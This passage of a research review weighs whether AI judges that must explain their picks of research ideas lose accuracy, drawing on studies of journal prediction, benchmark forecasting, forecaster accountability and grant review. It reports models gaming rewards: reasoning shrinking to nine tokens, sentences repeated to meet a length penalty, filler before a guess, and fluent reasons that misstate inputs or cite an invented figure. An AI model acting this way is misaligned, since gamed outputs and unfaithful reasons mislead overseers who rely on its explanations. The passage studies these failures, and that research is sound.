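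It is hard to tell how much the direct judges rely on topic. The best judge in psychology reached 85.5%, the highest figure for any field. Psychology's top tier includes two journals that mainly publish reviews of earlier research, and its bottom tier includes specialised titles such as Ecopsychology. A judge can probably recognise both a review and a specialised topic from the pitch. Gong and colleagues attribute the high score to psychology's more standardised conventions, and flagged the review journals for separate checks.

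Some of the skill carries over to other fields. GPT-4.1, trained only on management, scored 43.5% on economics pitches, compared with 29.5% without training. But it averaged only 37.9% over seven other fields, while the best judges trained within those fields averaged 65.3%. So most of what a judge learns is specific to its field, probably a mix of real taste in that field and knowledge of which topics go where.

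A paper's journal tier also depends on things that a pitch leaves out. A good idea may end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested whether a language model's scores for finance and accounting papers predicted where they would appear. On 41 accounting papers, the model's scores for correctness predicted publication in the top three journals within two years, but its scores for originality and significance did not. GPT-5's scores showed the same pattern. Perhaps models are poor at recognising originality, or journals reward it less than sound execution. If the second explanation is right, journal rankings are a weak guide for a system meant to find new directions.

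Standards also change over time. When the team trained Qwen3-30B on articles from 2015 to 2020 instead, its accuracy on the 2025 pitches fell from 58.3% to 46.7%, and it labelled too many pitches exceptional. The team attributes this to the top journals having become harder to get into.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journals favour incremental work, established methods and dominant paradigms, but argue that in fields where nobody can verify quality, the consensus of institutions over time "is the operational definition of taste". This definition is defensible if the aim is to predict editors. It also settles the question of the legibility tax by definition, because a good direction that journals failed to recognise could not exist. Anyone who thinks such directions exist needs a measure of success that does not depend on referees, such as a later benchmark score.

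### Papers that had already made their case

Even with a better measure of quality, these data would mostly lack ideas that nobody could justify, because researchers dropped them, failed to get funding for them or could not publish them. Every article, including those in the lowest tier, had got past editors and referees. Its authors had explained what was missing from earlier work, why their approach suited the question and what they had contributed, and the pitch summarizes that explanation.

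The data may include a few ideas that researchers could not explain at the start. Researchers sometimes follow a hunch and work out the rationale once they have the results, and the published article gives only the rationale. Such ideas would look well justified, and they cannot be identified from the pitches because every pitch is derived from a finished article.

The results from the direct judges therefore support a narrower claim than the second premise. These judges can rank ideas without giving reasons, but every idea they ranked came with a written argument. A reviewer who distrusted a verdict of "exceptional" could read the argument in the pitch.

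The editors' results are more informative than the judges' about whether a reviewer would accept the argument. Their majority vote identified only 23% of the pitches whose articles had appeared in the top journals, although every pitch included a justification. This suggests that reviewers would reject some successful ideas even after reading a real case for them. But a rating below "exceptional" is not a refusal to fund, and the referees who had accepted those same papers read them in full, with the methods and results. The editors may have missed these pitches as much because they had only 150 words and two minutes as because of the limits of explanation.

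Measuring what is lost by rejecting proposals requires rejected proposals that somebody pursued anyway. Journal records contain none, but funding agencies hold some rejected applications that were later funded elsewhere.

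## Predicting which research idea will score higher

Machine-learning papers often test a method on a shared benchmark, and public leaderboards list the scores, so researchers can measure success without relying on referees. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used those scores for outcome training. Its judges read a research goal and two ideas, then predicted which idea had done better on the benchmark. As in the study of journal tiers, some judges gave only a verdict and others had to write reasons first. On ideas unlike those the judges had trained on, the accuracy lost by writing reasons changed a good deal.

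### From leaderboards to pairs

The team started from leaderboards for language tasks on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. For each method, a language model read the paper that introduced it and described how the method works, leaving out its name, its results and any comparisons with other methods. The team checked the descriptions in the test set by hand and found problems in about 12% of them, which they corrected or removed.

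An idea's score on a leaderboard runs from 0 for the worst entry to 1 for the best. The team measured the gap between two ideas in standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores and kept the pairs whose gap was close to one, two or three. If the standard deviation is 0.2, for instance, ideas scoring 0.5 and 0.7 are one standard deviation apart and form a hard pair.

| Tier | Gap in standard deviations | All pairs | Pairs in the test |
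|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8–1.2 | 6,614 | 494 |
| Medium | 1.8–2.2 | 3,745 | 284 |
| Easy | 2.8–3.2 | 1,129 | 91 |
| Total | | 11,488 | 869 |

Even the hard tier leaves out the closest calls, since no pair has a gap below 0.8.

No idea appears in both the training pairs and the main test, but the team split each leaderboard's ideas from each period between them. A judge tested on two methods for a common-sense benchmark will therefore usually have been trained on how other methods from the same years ranked on it.

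### The same verdict in both orders

Language models often favour an option because of its position. Like Tong and colleagues, Mule and colleagues therefore counted a judge as correct only if it chose the better idea in both orders.

Random guessing scores about 25% under this rule. A judge that always picks the first idea scores 0%, while one that picks an idea at random and keeps that choice in both orders scores 50%. Qwen3-8B, the small open model that the team trained, scored 20.1% before training. It chose the same idea in both orders on only 29% of pairs, but was right on 69% of those. The untrained model evidently had some useful information, but its sensitivity to order mostly hid it.

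The strict score thus mixes judgment with steadiness. Whenever a judge's two verdicts differ, exactly one of them is right, so its accuracy on a single reading is

accuracy = strict score + ½ × (share of pairs with differing verdicts).

### One direct judge and four reasoning judges

The direct judge learned from the correct label alone. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 3 points for the right verdict and −3 for the wrong one. They could gain or lose one more point for putting their reasoning between the expected markers and stating the answer in the required form. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

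Three of the four reasoning judges began training by imitating written examples, and good examples were scarce. Mule and colleagues note that researchers often work out why a method succeeds only after seeing the results. They looked for papers that reported both ideas in a pair and explained why one did better, and found 170 examples among 10,619 training pairs. For one judge, they instead used arguments by GPT-5, keeping the 1,369 with the correct verdict.

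The table gives strict scores on three tests. The "other fields" test has 705 pairs from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, all from papers published in 2024 or later. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the independent test by a different method in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*.

| Judge | Reasons it ended up writing | Main test | Other fields | Independent test |
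|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None, by design | 77.10% | 45.67% | 63.43% |
| Reasoning, no examples first | None, or a few sentences repeated | 72.73% | 45.96% | 65.94% |
| Reasoning, examples from papers | Coherent | 71.35% | 48.37% | 61.83% |
| Reasoning, same examples, different learning algorithm | Short and superficial | 71.35% | 49.08% | 67.49% |
| Reasoning, examples by GPT-5 | Coherent | 68.93% | 41.10% | 56.46% |
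| GPT-5 without this training, most reasoning | Not examined | 61.10% | 45.96% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B before training, with reasoning | Not examined | 25.31% | 12.62% | 20.06% |

### How much of the gap comes from writing reasons

On the main test, the judge with coherent reasons derived from papers scored 5.75 points below the direct judge, but two details reduce this apparent loss of accuracy.

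The direct judge was more consistent than the coherent judge, giving the same verdict in both orders on 94% of pairs, compared with 88%. Using the formula above, their accuracy on a single reading was about 79.9% and 77.3%, a gap of 2.6 points. On the pairs where each was consistent, the two were almost equally accurate (81.7% and 80.9%), although these are not quite the same pairs. A judge that writes a fresh text each time it reads a pair may reach different verdicts partly because the texts differ. If so, a laboratory could recover some of the lost accuracy by asking several times and taking the majority verdict, though this would require more computation.

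The judge trained without examples stopped reasoning altogether, yet it still scored 4.4 points below the direct judge. Writing reasons cannot explain that gap, so something else about reinforcement learning in this set-up probably does. The coherent judge scored only 1.4 points below the judge trained without examples, a difference of 12 pairs out of 869. Readable reasoning may therefore lower the score on familiar ground by much less than 5.75 points. In the journal-tier study, too, the effect of the training method is mixed up with the effect of legibility.

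### How training on results wore the reasons away

The judge without examples wrote out its reasoning at some length for most of its training. After roughly 23,000 steps, its outputs suddenly grew much longer and its rewards fell sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to earn the format points and state a verdict, and the rewards returned to their earlier level. Because the reward was the same with or without reasoning, training did not bring the reasoning back.

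When Mule and colleagues penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, the judge repeated the same three or four sentences until its answer was long enough. One sample opens with the question of which of two ideas would do better on a test of physical common sense, repeats a sentence about one of the methods many times, and ends with the right verdict.

The judge with a different learning algorithm declined more gradually. It had started from the 170 examples, but over training its texts shrank to remarks such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. In another sample, it called one idea a framework for learning many tasks together and the other an efficient way of fine-tuning, then concluded without explanation that this gave the first an advantage.

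Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, found a similar collapse at Netflix, where they trained models to judge whether texts met guidelines on sensitivity and quality. With rewards for the final label only, the reasoning of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, shrank from about 300 tokens to 170 on one task. Its score on a scale where 1 is perfect fell from 0.805 to 0.749, so losing the reasoning may have cost something there. The team tried three remedies:

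- When they paid for length regardless of the verdict, the model produced nonsense up to the maximum length.
- When they penalised texts below a target length, much as Mule and colleagues did, it wrote filler and then guessed.
- When they paid for length only if the verdict was correct and the text stayed under the target, the score rose to 0.851, with texts of about 980 tokens.

The third remedy shows that the decay is avoidable, but it still rewards length rather than soundness. The team did not test whether a reader could use the longer texts to catch a wrong verdict.

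*Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) describes a very small model that learned to answer grade-school arithmetic problems with only digits, because one of its rewards was for giving a whole number, and it got fewer of them right. Mule and colleagues' judge also stopped writing out its reasoning steps, but its reward recovered, which suggests that the steps had contributed little to its verdicts.

### Coherent reasons that were wrong

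Even the coherent judge's reasons are poor evidence for its verdicts. Mule and colleagues print two samples of its output. In the first, one idea trains two networks on data with some wrong labels. Each network picks the examples that seem most reliable for the other to learn from, and the share of data they use falls during training. The other idea trains one network on all the data and adjusts for how often labels are wrong. The judge correctly prefers the pair of networks, but its stated reason is that they learn from all the data throughout, while the single network learns only from clean data. This is nearly the opposite of how the ideas were described.

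In the second sample, the coherent judge compares the same two ideas for physical common sense that the repetitive judge got right. It gives a fluent explanation but picks the wrong one. It treats one idea as a cut-down version of the other, which the descriptions do not support, and it cites a figure, 15% of the training data, that appears in neither description.

Two samples chosen for an appendix cannot show how common such errors are, but they show what would happen if this judge had to explain its verdicts. A reviewer who checked the first argument against the descriptions would reject a correct verdict, while one who went by the quality of the prose would accept both. Nobody tested the reasons on human readers, so "coherent" here means that Mule and colleagues found the texts consistent and on topic.

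The superficial remarks may be more revealing than the fluent arguments. The newer idea won in 57% of the training pairs and the older one in 18%; in the rest, both ideas were from the same year. The direct judge learned this pattern well, and was right on 84.9% of the test pairs where the newer idea had won, against 69.7% where the older one had. By Mule and colleagues' test for this bias, the judge that wrote "more recent" relied on recency less than the direct judge did, but it was the only one of the two whose output gave readers any hint of the shortcut.

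Mule and colleagues regard recency as a real feature of the field, since newer methods do tend to win, but a laboratory choosing between proposals that are all new can't use it. The closest match in their data is the 202 test pairs from the same year, on which the direct judge scored 65.4% and the coherent judge 64.9%. By contrast, description length affected the two judges differently. The coherent judge did 12.7 points better when the winner had the longer description, while the direct judge showed no reliable preference.

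### A model trained on its own reasons

Wen, Si and colleagues had compared the two kinds of training a year earlier, on a larger model, and found a much wider gap. They paired ideas only within a single paper, because scores in different papers may reflect different data or settings. The idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks counted as better. They trained on 6,000 pairs and tested on 1,585. Each test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of their base model, GPT-4.1, ended. The model could also use summaries of earlier papers.

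| GPT-4.1 | Strict score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.4% |
| Trained on the correct labels alone | 77.0% |
| Trained on its own reasoning, chosen at random | 48.0% |
| Trained on its own reasoning, chosen by a language model | 47.8% |

For the last two rows, the team had GPT-4.1 write several arguments per training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the model on one of the remaining arguments for each pair. This scored 29 points lower than training on labels, but the gap is not a good measure of the legibility tax. The team describe GPT-4.1 as performing close to chance before training, so many of the surviving arguments presumably reached the right answer by luck. Wen, Si and colleagues suspect that the arguments were unsound and taught the model little.

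Mule and colleagues' results support this reading. Their judges also gained little from imitating reasons, scoring 37.5% after training on examples from papers and 25.5% after training on examples written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning on outcomes then raised both scores to around 70%. Most of the skill came from the outcomes, whether or not the judge wrote anything before its verdict. The second study seems to measure the tax better than the first, because its reasoning judges had learned from thousands of results as well as from arguments.

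Wen, Si and colleagues also compared their label-trained system with 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, on 45 difficult pairs of ideas. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair and wrote a rationale. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best researcher on each topic with hindsight raises the human score to 27. In a further test on pairs where the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, complexity often misled the researchers but not the system. These results are further evidence for the premise that outcome training finds better directions than people do, although a margin of seven pairs is small, and the study had no comparison group of researchers who judged without writing a rationale.

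The team describe the system as a black box that can rank ideas for people but is otherwise unsuited to working with them. The training that improved it most left its users with nothing to read.

### Away from the training data

The coherent judge trailed the direct judge by 5.75 points on the main test, or about 50 of 869 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. It led by 2.7 points on other fields (19 of 705 pairs) and trailed by 1.6 points on the independent test (28 of 1,750 pairs), and chance could easily produce either difference. So coherent reasons came with a detectable loss of accuracy on familiar leaderboards, but any effect elsewhere was too small to detect.

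It may be small in other fields because there was little skill left to lose. The direct judge's score fell from 77% to 46%, no better than GPT-5 without any of this training. If it gave the same verdict in both orders about 80% of the time, as Mule and colleagues report for a ranking exercise on these leaderboards, its accuracy on a single reading was about 56%, where chance is 50%. The coherent judge's was about 60%. The test itself may explain some of the fall, because it includes close calls that the main test leaves out and a different language model wrote its descriptions. On the 52 pairs whose papers all dated from 2025, the coherent judge was right on 30 and the direct judge on 28.

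The direct judge plausibly learned a good deal about particular leaderboards, such as which kinds of method tend to win on them, and this knowledge was useless elsewhere. If so, its advantage would be largest where a laboratory already has many results and smallest in a new field. But this does not mean that readable reasons transfer better. The judges with superficial reasons (67.49%) and no reasoning (65.94%) scored highest on the independent test, ahead of both the coherent judge and the direct judge. Their lead over the direct judge suggests that reinforcement learning helped on that test.

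The size of the tax depends on which judge a laboratory would use instead. On the independent test, the judge that gave coherent reasons scored 1.6 points lower than the direct judge and 5.7 points lower than the best judge available. The second gap is about the same as on the main test. A laboratory could not have known beforehand which judge would do best on unfamiliar ideas. Mule and colleagues also report only one result for each judge, so a second training run might have ranked them differently.

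They also compare their 67.49% with 51.4% for untrained GPT-4.1 on the same kind of test. After training on pairs built in the same way as the test, GPT-4.1 reached 77.0%, so a judge that has seen similar data still has a large advantage, though part of it may be due to GPT-4.1's size.

### Ideas that had all reached publication

Like the journal pitches, Mule and colleagues' data include few ideas that failed early or that nobody could justify, because every idea came from a paper and the instructions for writing the descriptions asked for the theory behind each method.

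Wen, Si and colleagues ran a small test on unreleased results. The results came from a project in which researchers had spent more than 100 hours implementing each idea, some proposed by AI and some by human experts. The system predicted whether each new idea beat its baseline and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%), which is encouraging but could be luck.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments themselves. Three language models proposed 288 changes to working solutions for eight machine-learning competitions. Half the prompts asked for a plausible change that would lower the score, so the data include many failures that papers would not report. Five models then predicted each new score from the idea and the code, without training on outcomes.

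More reasoning improved the stronger models' predictions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, the agreement between predictions and outcomes (R², where 1 is a perfect linear fit) rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. Under a simple mathematical model that Bansal and colleagues use, picking Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea from a large pool captures √R² of the best idea's gain, so more reasoning raises this share from about 59% to 70%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also improved, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly changed. The models could study the actual code, which gave them something to reason about, and three of the five did worse without it. However, every setting included some reasoning, and nobody examined whether a person could follow it.

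A language model wrote out each of the 288 ideas before anyone ran it, so this study also did not test ideas that are hard to explain. No reviewer in any of the three studies read a judge's reasons and decided whether an experiment should go ahead, so the studies don't measure the rejection cost.

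## Forecasters and grant reviewers who must give reasons

People who choose research projects usually have to win someone's approval, unlike the judges in the last two sections, and some forecasters have to defend their thinking. Studies of these people can compare those held accountable for their reasons with those held accountable for their results.

Psychologists call this kind of duty *accountability*. Under *outcome accountability*, people answer only for their results. Under *process accountability*, they answer for how they reached a judgment, and a bad result does not count against them if their method was sound. Requiring an explanation before each decision is a form of process accountability.

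Most researchers who study judgment have preferred process accountability. They worry that pressure for results makes people anxious, so they think less carefully and stick with failing investments. But most of the experiments behind this view lasted a single session, and the experimenters knew the right answer and the best way to reach it, whereas nobody knows either when choosing a research direction.

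### Ten months of forecasting

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two forms over a much longer period and on questions that nobody could answer in advance. They used a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities, could write justifications, and could change their forecasts until the answer was known.

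Chang and colleagues first gave everyone in the main experiment a 90-minute course in good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. They then randomly assigned each person to one of three scoring systems. They judged the outcome group only on accuracy and gave its members scores whenever one of their questions closed.

The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written justifications were. Chang and colleagues told this group that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores. The hybrid group was held equally accountable for accuracy and process.

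Chang and colleagues measured error with the *Brier score*. For each possible answer, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not), squares it, and adds up the squares. A forecaster who gives 75% to the right answer on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible scores 2. They averaged each group's forecasts every day and scored the average.

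| Group | What its members answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | Good practice and useful explanations | 0.330 | 59% |
| No accountability (separate pool) | Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The last column converts each error into the probability that a forecaster would have to give the right answer on every yes-or-no question to do equally well. For the outcome group's average, that probability is 63%.

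The process group's error was 19% higher than the outcome group's. Because forecasters were assigned to the groups at random, the scoring system probably caused the gap. Among individual forecasters the difference was smaller, and on a second measure of error it was too small to detect. The gap grew when Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts, possibly because people who follow the same guidelines make similar mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel.

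The comparison with unaccountable forecasters is weaker because they came from a separate pool that had heard about the tournament through press coverage, and they received neither training nor feedback. An outcome-accountable group from that same pool had an error of 0.282, so the pool itself probably made little difference. Forecasters accountable for their explanations therefore seem to do better than those with no accountability, but worse than those accountable for results.

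### Falling behind as results came in

Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common errors, and to hold people back later, because they discourage experimentation. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. In the averaged forecasts, the gap also widened by 0.042 between each question's first day and its last.

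This pattern suggests that the outcome group learned more from the results, but it also had better feedback. Members of the process group could see how their questions turned out, but they did not get a breakdown of their own accuracy until the season ended. Some of the gap may therefore come from poorer feedback rather than the duty to explain.

The hybrid group helps to separate the two explanations because it was scored on both its reasoning and its results. Its members were about as accurate individually as the outcome group's throughout the season, though the error of its average forecast was 7% higher. An AI system trained on outcomes and also asked to explain its choices would be closer to the hybrid group than to the process group. On this evidence, having to give reasons as well reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for people, and most of the loss comes from scoring reasons instead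 of results.

In all three groups, forecasters who reported more use of the guidelines were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to use them and still did worst. Perhaps careful people both follow guidelines and forecast well, and rewarding others for following the guidelines does not make them careful. Similarly, a good argument in a research proposal may be a fair sign of a good idea, but it could become a less reliable sign once people are rewarded for arguing well.

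Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one chance to design each scoring system, and that a different version of process accountability might have done better. They drew on three earlier years of data about what accurate forecasters do. They also point out that the conditions were good for learning from results, because participants faced more than 130 questions with clear answers within ten months. A person who picks research directions might see only a handful of outcomes in that time.

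Other work gives less reason to expect either kind of accountability to help. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Philip Tetlock supervised, reports that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Tetlock, who also worked on the tournament, told Julie Beck of The Atlantic that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

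### The most persuasive group was the least accurate

The tournament also measured how often people revised their own forecasts after reading someone else's justification. The readers were the trained forecasters who rated the justifications, and they did not see the writer's probability. They revised their forecasts after 10.6% of readings for the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group.

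About 85% of these revisions made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group wrote the justification. Per 1,000 readings, the process group's explanations therefore led to about 90 improved forecasts and the outcome group's to about 70. This is a benefit of making people explain themselves, though some of it may have come from prompting readers to look at a question again, since forecasts tend to improve as an event gets closer.

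The same figures suggest that explanations are a poor guide to whom to believe. A panel that chose forecasters by how often their reasoning changed minds would have chosen the process group, which made the worst forecasts of the three groups. Readers acted on the outcome group's explanations less often, but the explanations were just as useful when readers did act on them.

Forecasts in the tournament counted even if their explanations were unconvincing. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy forecasters lose by having to give reasons, but it gives only indirect evidence about what is lost when forecasts are rejected because their explanations don't convince.

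### Reasons for liking a jam

A much smaller experiment offers one explanation of how giving reasons could make a judgment worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

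JoVE's teaching summary *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* reports the researchers' explanation that introspection probably drew the students' attention to features of the jams that were easy to notice but did not matter. Gong and colleagues suspect that writing an argument first did similar harm to their reasoning judge.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. They argue that thinking about reasons can change those preferences for the worse when an unrepresentative reason comes to mind. They acknowledge that the change alone does not prove harm, because the new preference could be better informed. Both researchers from the 1991 experiment worked on this follow-up, so it is not an independent replication.

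The jam study was small and used expert opinion as its standard of quality, whereas the tournament scored people's forecasts against actual events. People in the jam study also had to explain a feeling, with no chance to learn whether the explanation had misled them. The tournament's hybrid group had months of feedback and lost little by explaining. If feedback is what protects people, the jam effect may be a greater danger to those who judge research and seldom learn the results.

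### Low scores for the most novel proposals

Grant reviewers come closer to a real explanation requirement, because a proposal that does not convince them usually gets no money. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how a proposal's novelty affects the scores reviewers give it. They worked with an American medical school that was inviting ideas for research on endocrine disease (disorders of the hormone system). The call asked for hypotheses and approaches, and submissions averaged about six pages, so reviewers were judging research directions rather than finished plans.

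The school received 150 proposals and recruited 142 accomplished researchers to review them. Boudreau and colleagues assigned each reviewer 15 proposals at random, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers rated the likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10, without knowing who the applicants or the other reviewers were. The average score was 5.7.

To measure novelty, the team had a librarian tag each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. They then ranked the proposals by the share of their term pairs that had never appeared together in the literature. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if 22 were new, its share would be one third.

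Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by an estimated 2.67 points (standard error 0.64). The estimate uses 689 scores of proposals from within the university whose authors' publication records the team could take into account. A straight line fits the data poorly, though, because scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty.

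Reviewers seem to want some novelty but mark down the proposals with the most unusual combinations. This penalty would especially hurt an AI system that finds directions people have missed, because its most distinctive picks would probably be in the most unusual fifth.

It is less clear whether the penalty is a mistake. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise the reviewers but not the novelty of the ideas, and they had no measure of how good any proposal was. They concede that very novel ideas may simply be worse on average. They argue against this partly by reasoning that if some novel ideas are excellent and others hopeless, reviewers' scores for them should vary more, but the scores did not. They conclude that reviewers misread ideas outside the framework they know.

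That argument is suggestive at best. Reviewers who all doubt a gamble may agree on a low score even when the ideas differ greatly in quality. In terms of the earlier formula for the tax, the study shows that reviewers accept fewer of the most novel picks, but it does not show whether the ones they reject are any good. If the penalty for novelty is a mistake, adding reviewers will not correct it, because averaging reduces random errors but not shared ones.

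The choice of reviewer also mattered, and the evidence for this is firmer because reviewers were assigned at random. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores would have moved each one about 32 places out of 150 on average. A laboratory that sends an AI system's proposal to its leading specialist in the subject has therefore probably chosen the strictest reader, who may also be the most discerning.

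That may not hold for every panel. Boudreau and colleagues cite an earlier study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which found that committees were more likely to fund applicants who had cited the committee members' work. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together.

### Directors who could overrule the reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, funds risky energy technology. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. A director designs a programme, such as one for better car batteries, and collects scores from outside reviewers, but does not have to follow them. The agency's head makes the final decision and nearly always accepts the director's recommendation.

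*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compared the directors' choices with those the reviewers' scores would have produced. It covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the directors selected 31%. Typically, three reviewers rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on several criteria.

They call a project *promoted* if it would not have been funded had proposals been chosen by score alone. The battery programme, for instance, chose nine of its 74 proposals, so a winner counts as promoted if its average score was not among the nine highest. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so the directors used the reviewers' opinions but often departed from them.

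Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. Suppose one proposal gets 3.5 from each of three reviewers, and another gets 5, 3.5 and 2. Goldstein and Kearney's estimate implies that a director was about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the second. The advantage seems to come from having one enthusiastic reviewer. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, a higher top score made selection more likely and a low bottom score made almost no difference.

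Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even after allowing for the average score. This finding is less certain, because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words. "Novel" and "risky" made no detectable difference after the same adjustment.

The two studies do not show that the directors rescued the sort of proposal that the medical reviewers had marked down. In the medical school's data, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so a director who looked for disagreement there would not have found the novel ones. At ARPA-E, reviews containing the word "novel" had about the same scores as those without it, and reviews containing "risky" had higher scores. That may be because the agency asks for high-risk ideas and its reviewers know it.

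In interviews, several directors said that they ignored the scores and read the written comments. Others wanted a spread of technical approaches so that at least one might reach the programme's target, and a reviewer who sees only a few proposals cannot judge that spread. Staff also said that directors sometimes gave a review more or less weight because of what they knew about the reviewer. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes selection as relying on the directors' discernment rather than strict adherence to review scores. Directors can usually explain this kind of discernment to a colleague.

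ARPA-E still required reasons, but they had to satisfy only one expert, who saw the whole programme. Executive Gov, a news site, reports that directors' ideas for programmes go through several rounds of testing before anyone pitches them to the agency. The promoted projects are therefore good examples of directions that fail to persuade a panel, but because someone could justify them, they cannot show how directions that nobody can justify would do.

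### How the promoted projects did

Goldstein and Kearney used publications, patent applications and market engagement, such as private investment or a new company, as early signs of progress. The table compares projects promoted on their average score with the other projects, controlling for grant size, programme and type of organisation.

| Early result | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects (percentage points) | Standard error |
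|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | 7.6 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | 11.6 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | 8.5 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 | 7.1 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 | 7.6 |

The differences are small and vary in direction, and Goldstein and Kearney conclude that promoted projects performed equally well on average. But the standard errors are large enough that the data are compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application.

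Promoted projects did worse under one definition of promotion. Projects that a ranking by lowest score would have excluded were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application and about 11 points less likely to show any early result. With 15 comparisons, one or two may stand out by chance. But a harsh reviewer may sometimes spot a real problem, and the directors gave low scores almost no weight.

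Equal performance has at least two explanations. The scores may have contained little information about success, so anyone could have safely ignored them. Or the scores were informative, and the directors knew enough to pick out the exceptions. Management after selection also matters. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) lists active project management among the key elements of this funding model, and a director who has backed a project against the reviewers' advice may well give it more help. ARPA-E also changed many budgets partway through, and adjusting funding in stages might suit AI proposals too.

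The early results cover at most six years, but ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system over decades. If a few projects eventually provide most of the value, average publication and patenting rates will be weak evidence of whether the directors chose well.

### The proposals nobody funded

Estimating the rejection cost also requires the high-scoring proposals that the directors passed over, which Goldstein and Kearney call *demoted*. If ARPA-E had strictly followed the reviewers, it would have funded these instead of the promoted projects, so the demoted proposals correspond to F in the formula and the promoted projects to R. ARPA-E could observe R but had no results for F.

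Suppose that 75% of promoted projects produced an early result, and that 65% of the demoted proposals would have done so. Following the reviewers would then have replaced 55% of the projects with ones ten points less likely to produce an early result, lowering the programme's overall rate by 5.5 points. If 85% of the demoted proposals would have produced an early result, following the reviewers would have raised the overall rate by 5.5 points. The data are consistent with both 65% and 85%.

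Goldstein and Kearney mention other studies in which ARPA-E's projects compared well with other Department of Energy projects, and its start-ups with other clean-technology start-ups. These comparisons are some evidence that ARPA-E's approach works as a whole, but they can't separate the effect of the directors' choices from that of their management or the quality of the agency's applicants.

An ordinary grant panel sees how the projects it approved turned out but learns nothing about the ones it refused. Studies of NIH grants have the same problem, and they disagree even about the approved projects. Goldstein and Kearney cite one study that found that better scores went with more publications and citations, a reanalysis of the same data that found this only among the top scores, and a study at one NIH institute that found no link. Even if scores hardly distinguish good projects from bad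 ones within the approved group, they may still distinguish approved projects from refused ones, which may be much worse.

An agency could fill both gaps by drawing lots between the promoted and demoted proposals in each programme and tracking the results of both groups. A cheaper method would be to trace rejected proposals that were funded elsewhere. Boudreau and colleagues note that authors drop between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the related lines of research. The proposals that authors keep pursuing would provide some evidence, although those authors are probably unusually determined or well connected. The abandoned proposals have no results, so they cannot be used for outcome training either.

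## Pneumonia risk: a readable model as accurate as opaque ones

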